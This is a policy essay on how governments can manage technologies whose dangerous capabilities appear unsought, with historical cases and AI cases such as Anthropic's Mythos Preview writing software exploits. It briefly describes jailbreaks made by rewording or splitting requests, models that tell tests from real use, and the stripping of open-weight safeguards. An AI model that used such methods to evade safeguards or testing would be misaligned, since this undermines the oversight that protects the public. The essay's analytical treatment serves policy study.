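# How Governments Can Manage Strategic Technologies Whose Dangerous Capabilities Appear Without Warning

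## What does it mean for a dangerous capability to appear unsought?

A strategic technology can change the balance of power between states or the security of a whole society. Nuclear fission is the standard example, but cryptography, biological engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) also qualify. Most strategic technologies are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, or both protective and harmful ones. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them or help intruders exploit them.

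An unsought capability is something a technology can do that its developers were not trying to achieve. They may have wanted a medicine, a toy or a better office assistant, and what they made also turned out to have a dangerous use. Governments tend to learn of such a capability late, because nobody was building it for them or watching for it.

In a government-run weapons programme, by contrast, the state picks the goal, pays the scientists, classifies their work and decides who may have the result. It may not know whether or when the design will work, but it knows what it is looking for, so it can write the secrecy rules and the plans for use before the first test. A company developing a commercial product has no reason to write such plans. Its staff look for evidence that the product works, the company normally then sells it or publishes the results, and there may be no official present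 when someone notices that the product can also do something dangerous. At that point, the state neither knows about the capability nor possesses the technology, as it would have in its own programme.

A dangerous capability is unsought if the developer did not aim for it, even if other people later do. Companies sold hobbyist quadcopter drones for aerial photography, and soldiers later deliberately used them to drop grenades. An unsought capability can still be foreseeable. A firm that trains an AI model to write good code is not trying to build a hacking tool, but anyone who has thought about how hackers work could guess that coding and hacking are closely related skills.

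### Surprise without an adversary

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution essay by Maria Langan Riekhof and Herb Lin (2026), provides the most useful vocabulary for the government's side of the problem. It defines a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The development must surprise a decision maker responsible for policy in the area, not just the press.

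Older writing on strategic surprise dealt with attacks by enemies, such as Pearl Harbor, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and September 11th. In those cases somebody planned the surprise, often using deception, and an intelligence service could in principle have uncovered the plan. Langan Riekhof and Lin extend the concept to surprises without a perpetrator, writing that technological disruptions can occur "without human intention or direct involvement at all". Intelligence services cannot detect such disruptions by searching for hostile plans.

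They sort technological surprises into six categories, according to the point in a technology's life at which the surprise comes.

| Category | What decision makers did not expect | An example from Langan Riekhof and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A discovery that upsets accepted science | Prions (1982), which challenged the view that infection requires DNA or RNA and later forced changes in food and blood safety |
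| Timing | The early arrival of something they knew to be possible | The Soviet atomic bomb of August 1949, at least five years ahead of intelligence estimates |
| Unintended application | A new use for an existing technology | Consumer quadcopters in the war in Ukraine |
| Diffusion | The speed or scale of adoption | Facebook, which grew from a college network into a global source of news in a decade |
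| Later effects | Consequences that show themselves only after long use | Asbestos, an effective industrial material that causes cancer |
| Cascades | The joint effect of several technologies | The internet, once personal computers and smartphones had spread |

Unintended application is the category closest to an unsought capability. Diffusion comes next, because it governs how soon other people can use what one developer has found. Emergence, timing and cascades matter in some cases, for instance when a tool that is harmless alone supplies the missing part of something else. Slow harms, such as those from asbestos, fall mostly outside the subject because regulators have years to deal with them by ordinary means. Surprising and unsought capabilities need separate names, because one country can be surprised by a capability that another deliberately pursued. Soviet physicists were trying to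 build an atomic bomb, and when they succeeded in 1949, only the date surprised Washington.

Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that the greatest future risk will come from unplanned uses of technologies, more than from any failure to forecast the technologies themselves. They support this with historical examples rather than a count, and they call their framework provisional. Their definition is also awkward, because whether a surprise is strategic depends partly on how policymakers react to it, which they concede makes the label "somewhat discretionary". Historians can work with such a definition, but an official deciding whether to alert a minister needs a test that can be applied before the minister reacts.

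Warning does not always prevent surprise. Leaders may hear a warning too early, think the event improbable, or be dealing with a more urgent crisis. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 shocked American policymakers in 2025, although most AI researchers had expected it.

### How an AI model acquires abilities nobody specified

With AI, the gap between what a developer wants and what it gets begins with how models are made. Engineers do not write the abilities of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train a model instead. They feed very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple processing units in many layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a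 weight. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and this repeats across all the data. The finished model is an enormous set of numbers that capture patterns in the data, and no person chose most of those patterns.

A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks. Developers can also let a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Both techniques have recently produced large gains, so a model's abilities can keep growing after the expensive initial training ends.

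The developer chooses a training objective and then has to find out by experiment what abilities the model acquired. According to Bengio and colleagues, new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Pre-release testing is therefore important. Testers examine a model for dangerous capabilities before people outside the developer can use it. They might ask it to find a flaw in a program or correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure, then compare its work with a human expert's.

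A positive result in such a test is good evidence that a model has the capability, but a negative result is weaker evidence that it lacks it. The testers may not have asked in the right way, later refinement may raise the model's performance, and some models now distinguish a test from real use. Results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Several companies faced this problem in 2025, when their models improved at science, as the companies wanted, but testing could not rule out that the same models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies released them with extra safeguards.

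Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse certain requests and filters that block certain answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore them. Users can sometimes do this by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into small, innocent-looking steps, though Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder. Jailbreaks are possible because safeguards block access to a capability without removing it.

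A safeguard's value also depends on who holds the model's weights. A company that keeps them on its own computers can tighten a filter, close a user's account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Researchers and poorer institutions gain a great deal from this. But nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and can run the model unmonitored.

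### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge described the general predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument with extracts from the book. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology to prevent them. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early in a technology's development, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

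Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog, leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Seventy years later everyone knew the effects, but governments could change hardly anything. He called the cause entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. The people who make a living from it also resist.

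Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. He had little faith in better forecasting and advised developers to prefer "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Audley Genus and Andy Stirling (2018) point out that later writers tend to cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and choosing systems that tolerate error.

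Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could have worked out what monitoring it would cost. He concludes that following the advice requires at least some ability to predict, which people have in most real cases, and that planners should make sure some, but not necessarily all, of the options they pursue are corrigible. The objection is a good one against expensive precautions, but it is weaker when the reversible choice requires little sacrifice, as when a developer waits a few weeks before publishing something it can never take back.

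Control of new technologies since 1980 has also gone better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still emits known pollutants, which regulators know how to limit. Civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records because a limited number of competent organisations run them, with layers of precaution built into equipment and training. The article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the cases that remain hard. General-purpose AI fits that description rather well, but some of its dangers are familiar too. When an AI model discovers a software flaw, engineers fix it in the usual way.

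Unsought capabilities change the dilemma in one important respect, its timing. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Cars became harder to control gradually, over decades of road-building, but control over model weights or a recipe largely ends on the day they are published. Similarly, Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that the software for autonomous weapons spreads easily through copying, and that destroying know-how people already have may be far harder than stopping it from spreading in the first place.

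If a developer discovers the capability while testing its product before release, it knows of the danger while it can still change the product, so both of Collingridge's conditions hold at once. This period may last only weeks, and a government can use it only if the developer tells it about the capability.

A related idea is the pacing problem, in which technology develops faster than the institutions that govern it. For example, *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* says that European rules on genetic engineering have not kept up with newer products. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) attributes the problem to developers' better information, companies' ability to outbid governments for talent, lobbying by those who profit from existing policy, and the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects, which Collingridge described.

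### Warning time and response time

How dangerous an unsought capability is to a society depends on warning time and response time. Warning time runs from when a government learns of the capability to when others can use it for harm. Response time is how long the government and society need to put a working defence or restriction in place. If response time is longer than warning time, the difference is a period of exposure, during which people can do the harm and no adequate defence or restriction is in place.

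Suppose a government learns of a dangerous capability on the day a company releases a new frontier model. If the company's safeguards hold, others may have to wait for an open-weight model that can do the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models lag the leading ones by about three months on average. If the government seeks an international agreement in response, that could take far longer. Trager records that by December 2021, the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had lasted eight years, yet governments had found virtually no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion. If talks on the new capability moved as slowly, it could be openly available for years before governments agreed on a response.

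These figures are rough. Three months is an average, and a particular dangerous skill may spread sooner or later than general ability does. Theft of the weights or a successful jailbreak could cut the warning to days. How much warning is enough also depends on the response. A treaty is about the slowest, and a software company can often repair a known flaw long before diplomats have settled an agenda, so a warning too short for a treaty may still be long enough for a repair.

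A government can lengthen its warning time by learning of the capability earlier or by delaying its spread. It can shorten its response time mainly by passing laws, hiring staff and building or rehearsing defences beforehand. Warning time starts only when the government learns of the capability, so a developer that studies one for six weeks and reports it on release day deprives the government of six weeks' warning. The government loses more time if the report goes unread or reaches an office with no power to act on it.

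## When have unsought capabilities appeared before AI?

Long before frontier AI models existed, chemists, physicists, mathematicians and biologists discovered dangerous capabilities they were not looking for. Four cases are documented well enough to trace from discovery to the government's response: a German nerve agent, nuclear fission, public-key cryptography and an Australian virus experiment.

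### Tabun

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he made tabun, the first nerve agent. The Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Gerhard Schrader* dates the synthesis to 23 December 1936 and says he hoped to help reduce world hunger. Tabun was far too poisonous to people for farm use.

The German state had nobody in the laboratory, but a Nazi decree obliged inventors to report anything with military potential, as Lockwood (2009) explains in *Six-Legged Soldiers Part Two*. Schrader understood what he had found and reported it to the Army Weapons Office in Berlin, which wanted better gases than those used in the First World War. It is hard to establish how long he waited to report it, partly because histories differ on when he made the discovery. The University of Bristol's *Tabun* dates the discovery to 1937 and the first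 industrial production to 1942. On those dates, at most six years passed between the insecticide experiment and a factory making a chemical weapon.

Germany stockpiled tabun during the Second World War but did not use it against the Allies. Albert Speer, Hitler's minister for armaments production, said afterwards that sensible army people thought gas warfare insane, because American air superiority would have brought catastrophe on German cities. The University of Bristol, which quotes him, also mentions that Hitler had himself been a victim of gas. Fear of retaliation therefore probably did more than any rule to prevent tabun's use. It did not deter Iraq, which the United Nations confirmed used tabun against Iran in the 1980s.

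The decree worked well as a way for a government to find out about such discoveries. It cost almost nothing and covered work inside a private company. But it depended on the chemist recognising the military use of his own failed insecticide, and it informed a government that wanted weapons while giving no warning to the countries at risk from tabun.

### Nuclear fission

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, were bombarding uranium with neutrons to study the elements this produced. In December 1938 they got a result they couldn't explain. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that it made sense only if the uranium nucleus had split in two. Each split releases a great deal of energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the resulting chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb.

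None of the four was trying to build a weapon, but Leo Szilard, a physicist and Hungarian refugee, had been expecting something of the kind for years. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what happened from private papers and interviews. Szilard had thought about chain reactions since 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action", the same dilemma Collingridge described in his book 45 years later. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also thought secrecy was contrary to science and suspected that he wanted to make money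 from the patent.

By the time Szilard heard of fission, it was too late to hide the discovery. Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced it at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, according to the American Institute of Physics. Physicists could still withhold the number of neutrons that each fission released. Szilard raised this with Fermi, then at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men considered themselves cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting, as he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the danger proved real.

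In March the Columbia group found that fission does release neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and then asked the journal to hold them. Szilard and his friends now had a workable plan. Authors would submit papers as usual, so that the submission date would show who had been first, and journals would delay printing while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

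Joliot's team refused in early April. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group needed to be first to win money for nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They also expected copies to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists surely understood the subject anyway. Finally, they had read an American news release that wrongly described their result as a confirmation of earlier work in Washington, and they concluded that the secret was out. Smyth's official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart's version is better supported because he worked from the French papers and cables.

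French physicists published their estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April 1939, and their paper alerted governments. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany one scientist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Officials in both countries soon supported research.

The warning to President Roosevelt took longer. Albert Einstein and Szilard wrote to him in August, and the letter reached him in October, ten months after the discovery. He set up a Uranium Committee, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes as poorly funded. It met on 21 October. SHiPS's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, a teaching resource, includes the question of when the research should become secret. The committee did not settle this. When Szilard pressed for secrecy in April 1940, he got only an admiral's suggestion that the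 scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactors, and he persuaded others to withhold theirs. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, unaware of the connection with weapons, published a result that pointed towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors. He proposed that they send papers on fission to his committee, which would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. (Weart dates the proposal to about the start of June, Smyth to a meeting in April.) Breit promised authors eventual publication with the original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government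 involvement.

The secrecy came late, but it may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and a colleague had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it would work in a reactor. Columbia kept the figure private. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to a much scarcer material that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but that is speculation. The secrecy also had a drawback, since British and French researchers neglected carbon too.

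Conditions in 1940 were unusually favourable for censorship. France was falling to the German army, which changed the minds of scientists who had opposed censorship six months earlier. The field was small, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. In 1939 the same people, with the same journals, had tried and failed to arrange it because one laboratory would not join.

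The Manhattan Project, a full state programme, began only in 1942. It produced the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Attempts at international control started after the weapon existed. Trager recounts that the Baruch Plan, an early attempt to place nuclear technology under United Nations control, failed partly because the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring. Treaties limiting tests and the spread of weapons came later.

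### Public-key cryptography

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In the 1970s, academics in the United States published a method that removed this need, called public-key cryptography. Each user has two linked keys, one published and one private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The inventors wanted secure communication for ordinary people and businesses.

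Public cryptography is the least clear example of an unsought capability, because the researchers did want codes that nobody could break. They did not intend to obstruct the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, but a good public code would do that anyway. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the government feared foreign states might adopt codes that the NSA could not read, or learn that their existing ones were weak. It also feared that publication might expose weaknesses in American codes. Some American encoding equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030, so it could not quickly replace whatever a new paper made obsolete.

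The NSA learned of the work as everyone else did, through grant proposals, patent applications, papers and conferences. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium on the new methods and received a letter warning that the speakers might break arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The institute held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing, and the government took no action. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

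The government also used secrecy orders, which forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, received one in 1978, six months after his university applied for a patent on an encryption device. He could have gone to prison for two years for disclosing it. The Patent Office did not explain the order, say when it would end or tell him how to appeal. It issued another order to three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew the first order in June 1978 and the second that October.

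Research funding gave the NSA a less public way to influence academic cryptography. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of this work, had agreed in 1977 to show the NSA proposals but reserved the right to ignore objections that came without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of a leading public-key system, and suggested they seek NSA funding instead. The NSF funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to those terms and negotiated different ones, and he did not receive his grant until September 1981.

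Senior officials moved no faster. In December 1979, more than two years after Meyer's letter, the chairman of a National Security Council subcommittee asked the defence and commerce secretaries to propose a national policy on cryptography, according to the NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency.

The compromise came from a group that the American Council on Education set up in 1980, made up of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review of papers before publication, partly because its members, none of whom had sought security clearance for the task, could not judge how much secrecy was needed. They proposed instead that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any objections as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could ask a five-person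 committee for a second opinion. Authors and publishers would remain free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, both of which it settled to everyone's satisfaction. That is a good record, but it covers only the papers that authors chose to submit. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. A law review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concludes that the voluntary system failed and calls for legislation. Wallerstein doubts that other fields could easily copy the system. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject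 as well as the authors did.

Publication continued, and so did conflict over it. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials had used export rules to restrict what researchers could present even at open meetings inside the United States. Public-key methods meanwhile became part of everyday commerce and now protect online payments. Wallerstein had already recorded the argument that strong codes would protect businesses from fraud and sabotage as they came to depend on electronic communication, and that too much secrecy could therefore damage national security.

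### Mousepox and the oversight of dual-use biology

In 1988 Ron Jackson, a virologist in Canberra, began looking for a contagious virus that would make rabbits sterile. Australia had used the rabbit disease myxomatosis to control them, but the virus had grown weaker and the rabbits more resistant. In *Designer Bugs*, Cohen (2002) recounts that Jackson switched to mice and to mousepox, a virus that infects them, because the rabbit genes he needed were hard to get. One of the viruses he and his colleague Ian Ramshaw modified instead killed mice that vaccination should have protected. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised the possibility that someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine in a similar way.

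Before publication, the head of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, contacted the government on the researchers' side, and the government had no objection to a paper. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* explains that officials found no violation of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. Pest control research passed this legal test easily because the treaty does not forbid work with a peaceful purpose, but officials could not use the test to judge whether a peaceful result was dangerous to publish.

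A better argument for publication was that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the government's decision rested largely on this concern. Publishing the paper would warn other laboratories, but it would also inform anyone who wanted to cause harm. By Jackson's account, four earlier papers had described a related effect in another animal virus, so this one probably revealed less than the headlines suggested. The *Journal of Virology* published it in February 2001.

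Later that year someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists. *Dual-use decision making* records 22 infections and five deaths, and says that dual-use biology became a policy question with the letters and the mousepox paper. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, credit a 2004 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, with naming the "dual use dilemma", but say that people largely ignored the issue until a dispute over bird flu in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a form of the H5N1 virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers voluntarily halted such work while governments and scientists argued over it.

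The United States issued its first general policy for overseeing such research in 2012, eleven years after the mousepox paper. It added a policy for universities and other research institutions in 2014, and in 2017 it introduced new oversight of pathogens that could start a pandemic. By then the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. The Intercept (2022) obtained reports of accidents between 2004 and 2021, some at highly secure laboratories. Covid-19 and concern about American-funded virus research in Wuhan prompted another overhaul in May 2024, as described in Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. A year later an executive order suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways.

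The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaces all the earlier policies. It bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to a single independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. It also replaces a list of covered work with a definition based on outcomes. One of those outcomes is weakening the effect of an immunisation, which Jackson and Ramshaw did by accident.

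The new policy deals with such accidents directly. Federally funded scientists must keep checking their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and tell their institution and funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose existing funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Like the German decree of the 1930s, the policy places the duty to report on the person who makes the discovery, though for the opposite purpose. The duty is demanding because that person must notice the danger and then halt their own project. The threat of losing funding gives scientists a reason to report, but it may also tempt some to avoid examining their results closely.

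The policy's effects depend largely on how agencies apply it. It gave them 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions and gave the institutions 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a public statement from the American Society for Microbiology warning that shutting down the broad categories of research the policy covers would impede the country's response to outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the wording allows results ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

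The policy's clearest gap is in its coverage of privately funded research. An institution that takes no federal funds is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal funds. An institution that does take federal funds must report dangerous work funded from other sources, but only once a year, which is a long time compared with 24 hours. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. The policy also would not have applied to the original mousepox experiment unless American money had paid for it.

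### Warning and response in the four cases

These four cases are famous because the capabilities proved important or the disputes became public, so they cannot show how often unsought capabilities appear or what share are harmless. They also probably make secrecy look less effective than it has been, because historians may never have heard of the dangerous products that companies abandoned or the discoveries that governments kept secret. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one measure. Breit's censorship, for example, was better designed, but a world war also helped it.

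The times in the table are approximate. They also depend on whose response one counts, because Germany responded to tabun by making a weapon.

| Case | Warning time | Response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabun | None for other countries from the decree, which informed only Berlin | Five to six years from discovery to industrial production, of a weapon rather than a defence | Germany stockpiled it but did not use it against the Allies; Iraq used it in the 1980s |
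| Nuclear fission | Almost ten years, from Roosevelt's warning in October 1939 to the Soviet test in August 1949 | About eight months from that warning to effective secrecy, and nearly three years to the Manhattan Project | The United States built the bomb first; early international control failed |
| Public-key cryptography | Little or none, because researchers were already publishing | At least three years from the 1977 dispute to a voluntary review of papers | Publication continued, and the technology became a standard protection for commerce |
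| Mousepox | Unknown; no publicly known attack has used the result | Eleven years from publication to the first general US policy, and 25 to the rules of 2026 | Federal rules cover federally funded research, but most privately funded work remains outside them |

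## Can a jump in AI capability be seen coming?

Leo Szilard expected a nuclear chain reaction for years before anyone discovered fission, but he had no way of working out when it would come. AI researchers, by contrast, can test each new model and plot how scores change with model size, the computing power used in training and release date. If dangerous skills followed such curves closely, a government could estimate when they would appear.

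### The debate over emergent abilities

A language model's loss falls very predictably as the model is scaled up. Loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next, and researchers have followed its fall along a smooth curve over a more than ten-million-fold range of scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which performance followed no such curve. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on these tasks stay close to random guessing as models grow, then climb steeply past a certain size.

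Simple arithmetic was one example. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached about 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 68 billion. Another example was Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested training a different kind. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with broadly the same design and three times the size, so GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a limit of the design.

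In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abruptness might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Marking answers right or wrong gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. The jumps disappear on smoother measures, such as loss.

Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six of their tasks, loss fell even among small models whose scores showed no improvement. But they pointed out that models also make sudden gains on tasks where an answer cannot be partly right, and they could not use loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Later work has not settled the matter. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes the abilities as abrupt and hard to foresee by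 extrapolation, though it also discusses whether they really exist.

The 2023 reply is encouraging for forecasters because it suggests that a better measure can reveal progress earlier. But the danger can still appear suddenly, because an intruder who completes only 31 of the 32 steps needed to steal a database does not get the database, though they may do some damage on the way.

### How small gains add up to a leap

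The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database on the network. If a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at every step, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing the whole attack is *p*³².

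| Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 97% | 38% | 20.1 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the average attempt gets about three times as far, while complete success becomes about 21 times as likely. A tester who measures average progress could therefore report steady improvement, while one who counts only complete successes could report a sudden leap, and both would be accurate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a compromise: testers group the 32 steps into nine milestones and give credit for each, so they can see progress before any model finishes.

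Second attempts have a similar effect. A model that succeeds at a step 90% of the time will succeed 99% of the time if it can retry once after a failure, provided that the attempts are independent and failing has no consequences. With the time and computing power to try again, it would move from the top row of the table to the bottom one without any new skill.

Testers limit how much a model may do before it must stop, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI reports that until recently, raising this limit rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they were doing and recovered badly from mistakes. Since November 2025, however, the best models have made good use of limits 10 to 50 times higher in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limit changes how capable a model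 appears and even how fast the whole field seems to be moving. A government reading a graph of AI progress therefore needs to know what limit the testers set.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent jump came from the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would have very strong general abilities. For the first time, the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under its Project Glasswing programme.

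Its staff had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and then write exploits for them, which are working attacks that use a flaw to make a program do something it should not. In the post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's own security testers write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

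By that account, Anthropic did not set out to give the model hacking skills. The explanation is plausible, since an exploit is code and building one takes many steps of reasoning and experiment. But outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic has not published its training data, and "explicitly" does not rule out security material among the ordinary programming tasks. Anthropic could have foreseen that a model better at programming would be better at hacking, but it could not easily have foreseen how much better.

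Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. When Anthropic asked it to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits.

The number should be read cautiously because Anthropic ran the formal version of the test without the browser's process sandbox, which normally confines an attack, and because nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

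Another of Anthropic's tests shows why the scoring matters. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause in each on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. The number in the top tier rose from zero to ten. This change would have looked like the sudden appearance of a new capability to someone tracking only complete control, but like a large improvement in an existing one to someone counting crashes.

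People also needed little expertise to use the new skill. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

Anthropic said little in public to suggest this. In March 2026, when staff were already using Mythos Preview, the company wrote that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was true of Opus 4.6, but an official who relied on it to predict the next few months would have been badly wrong.

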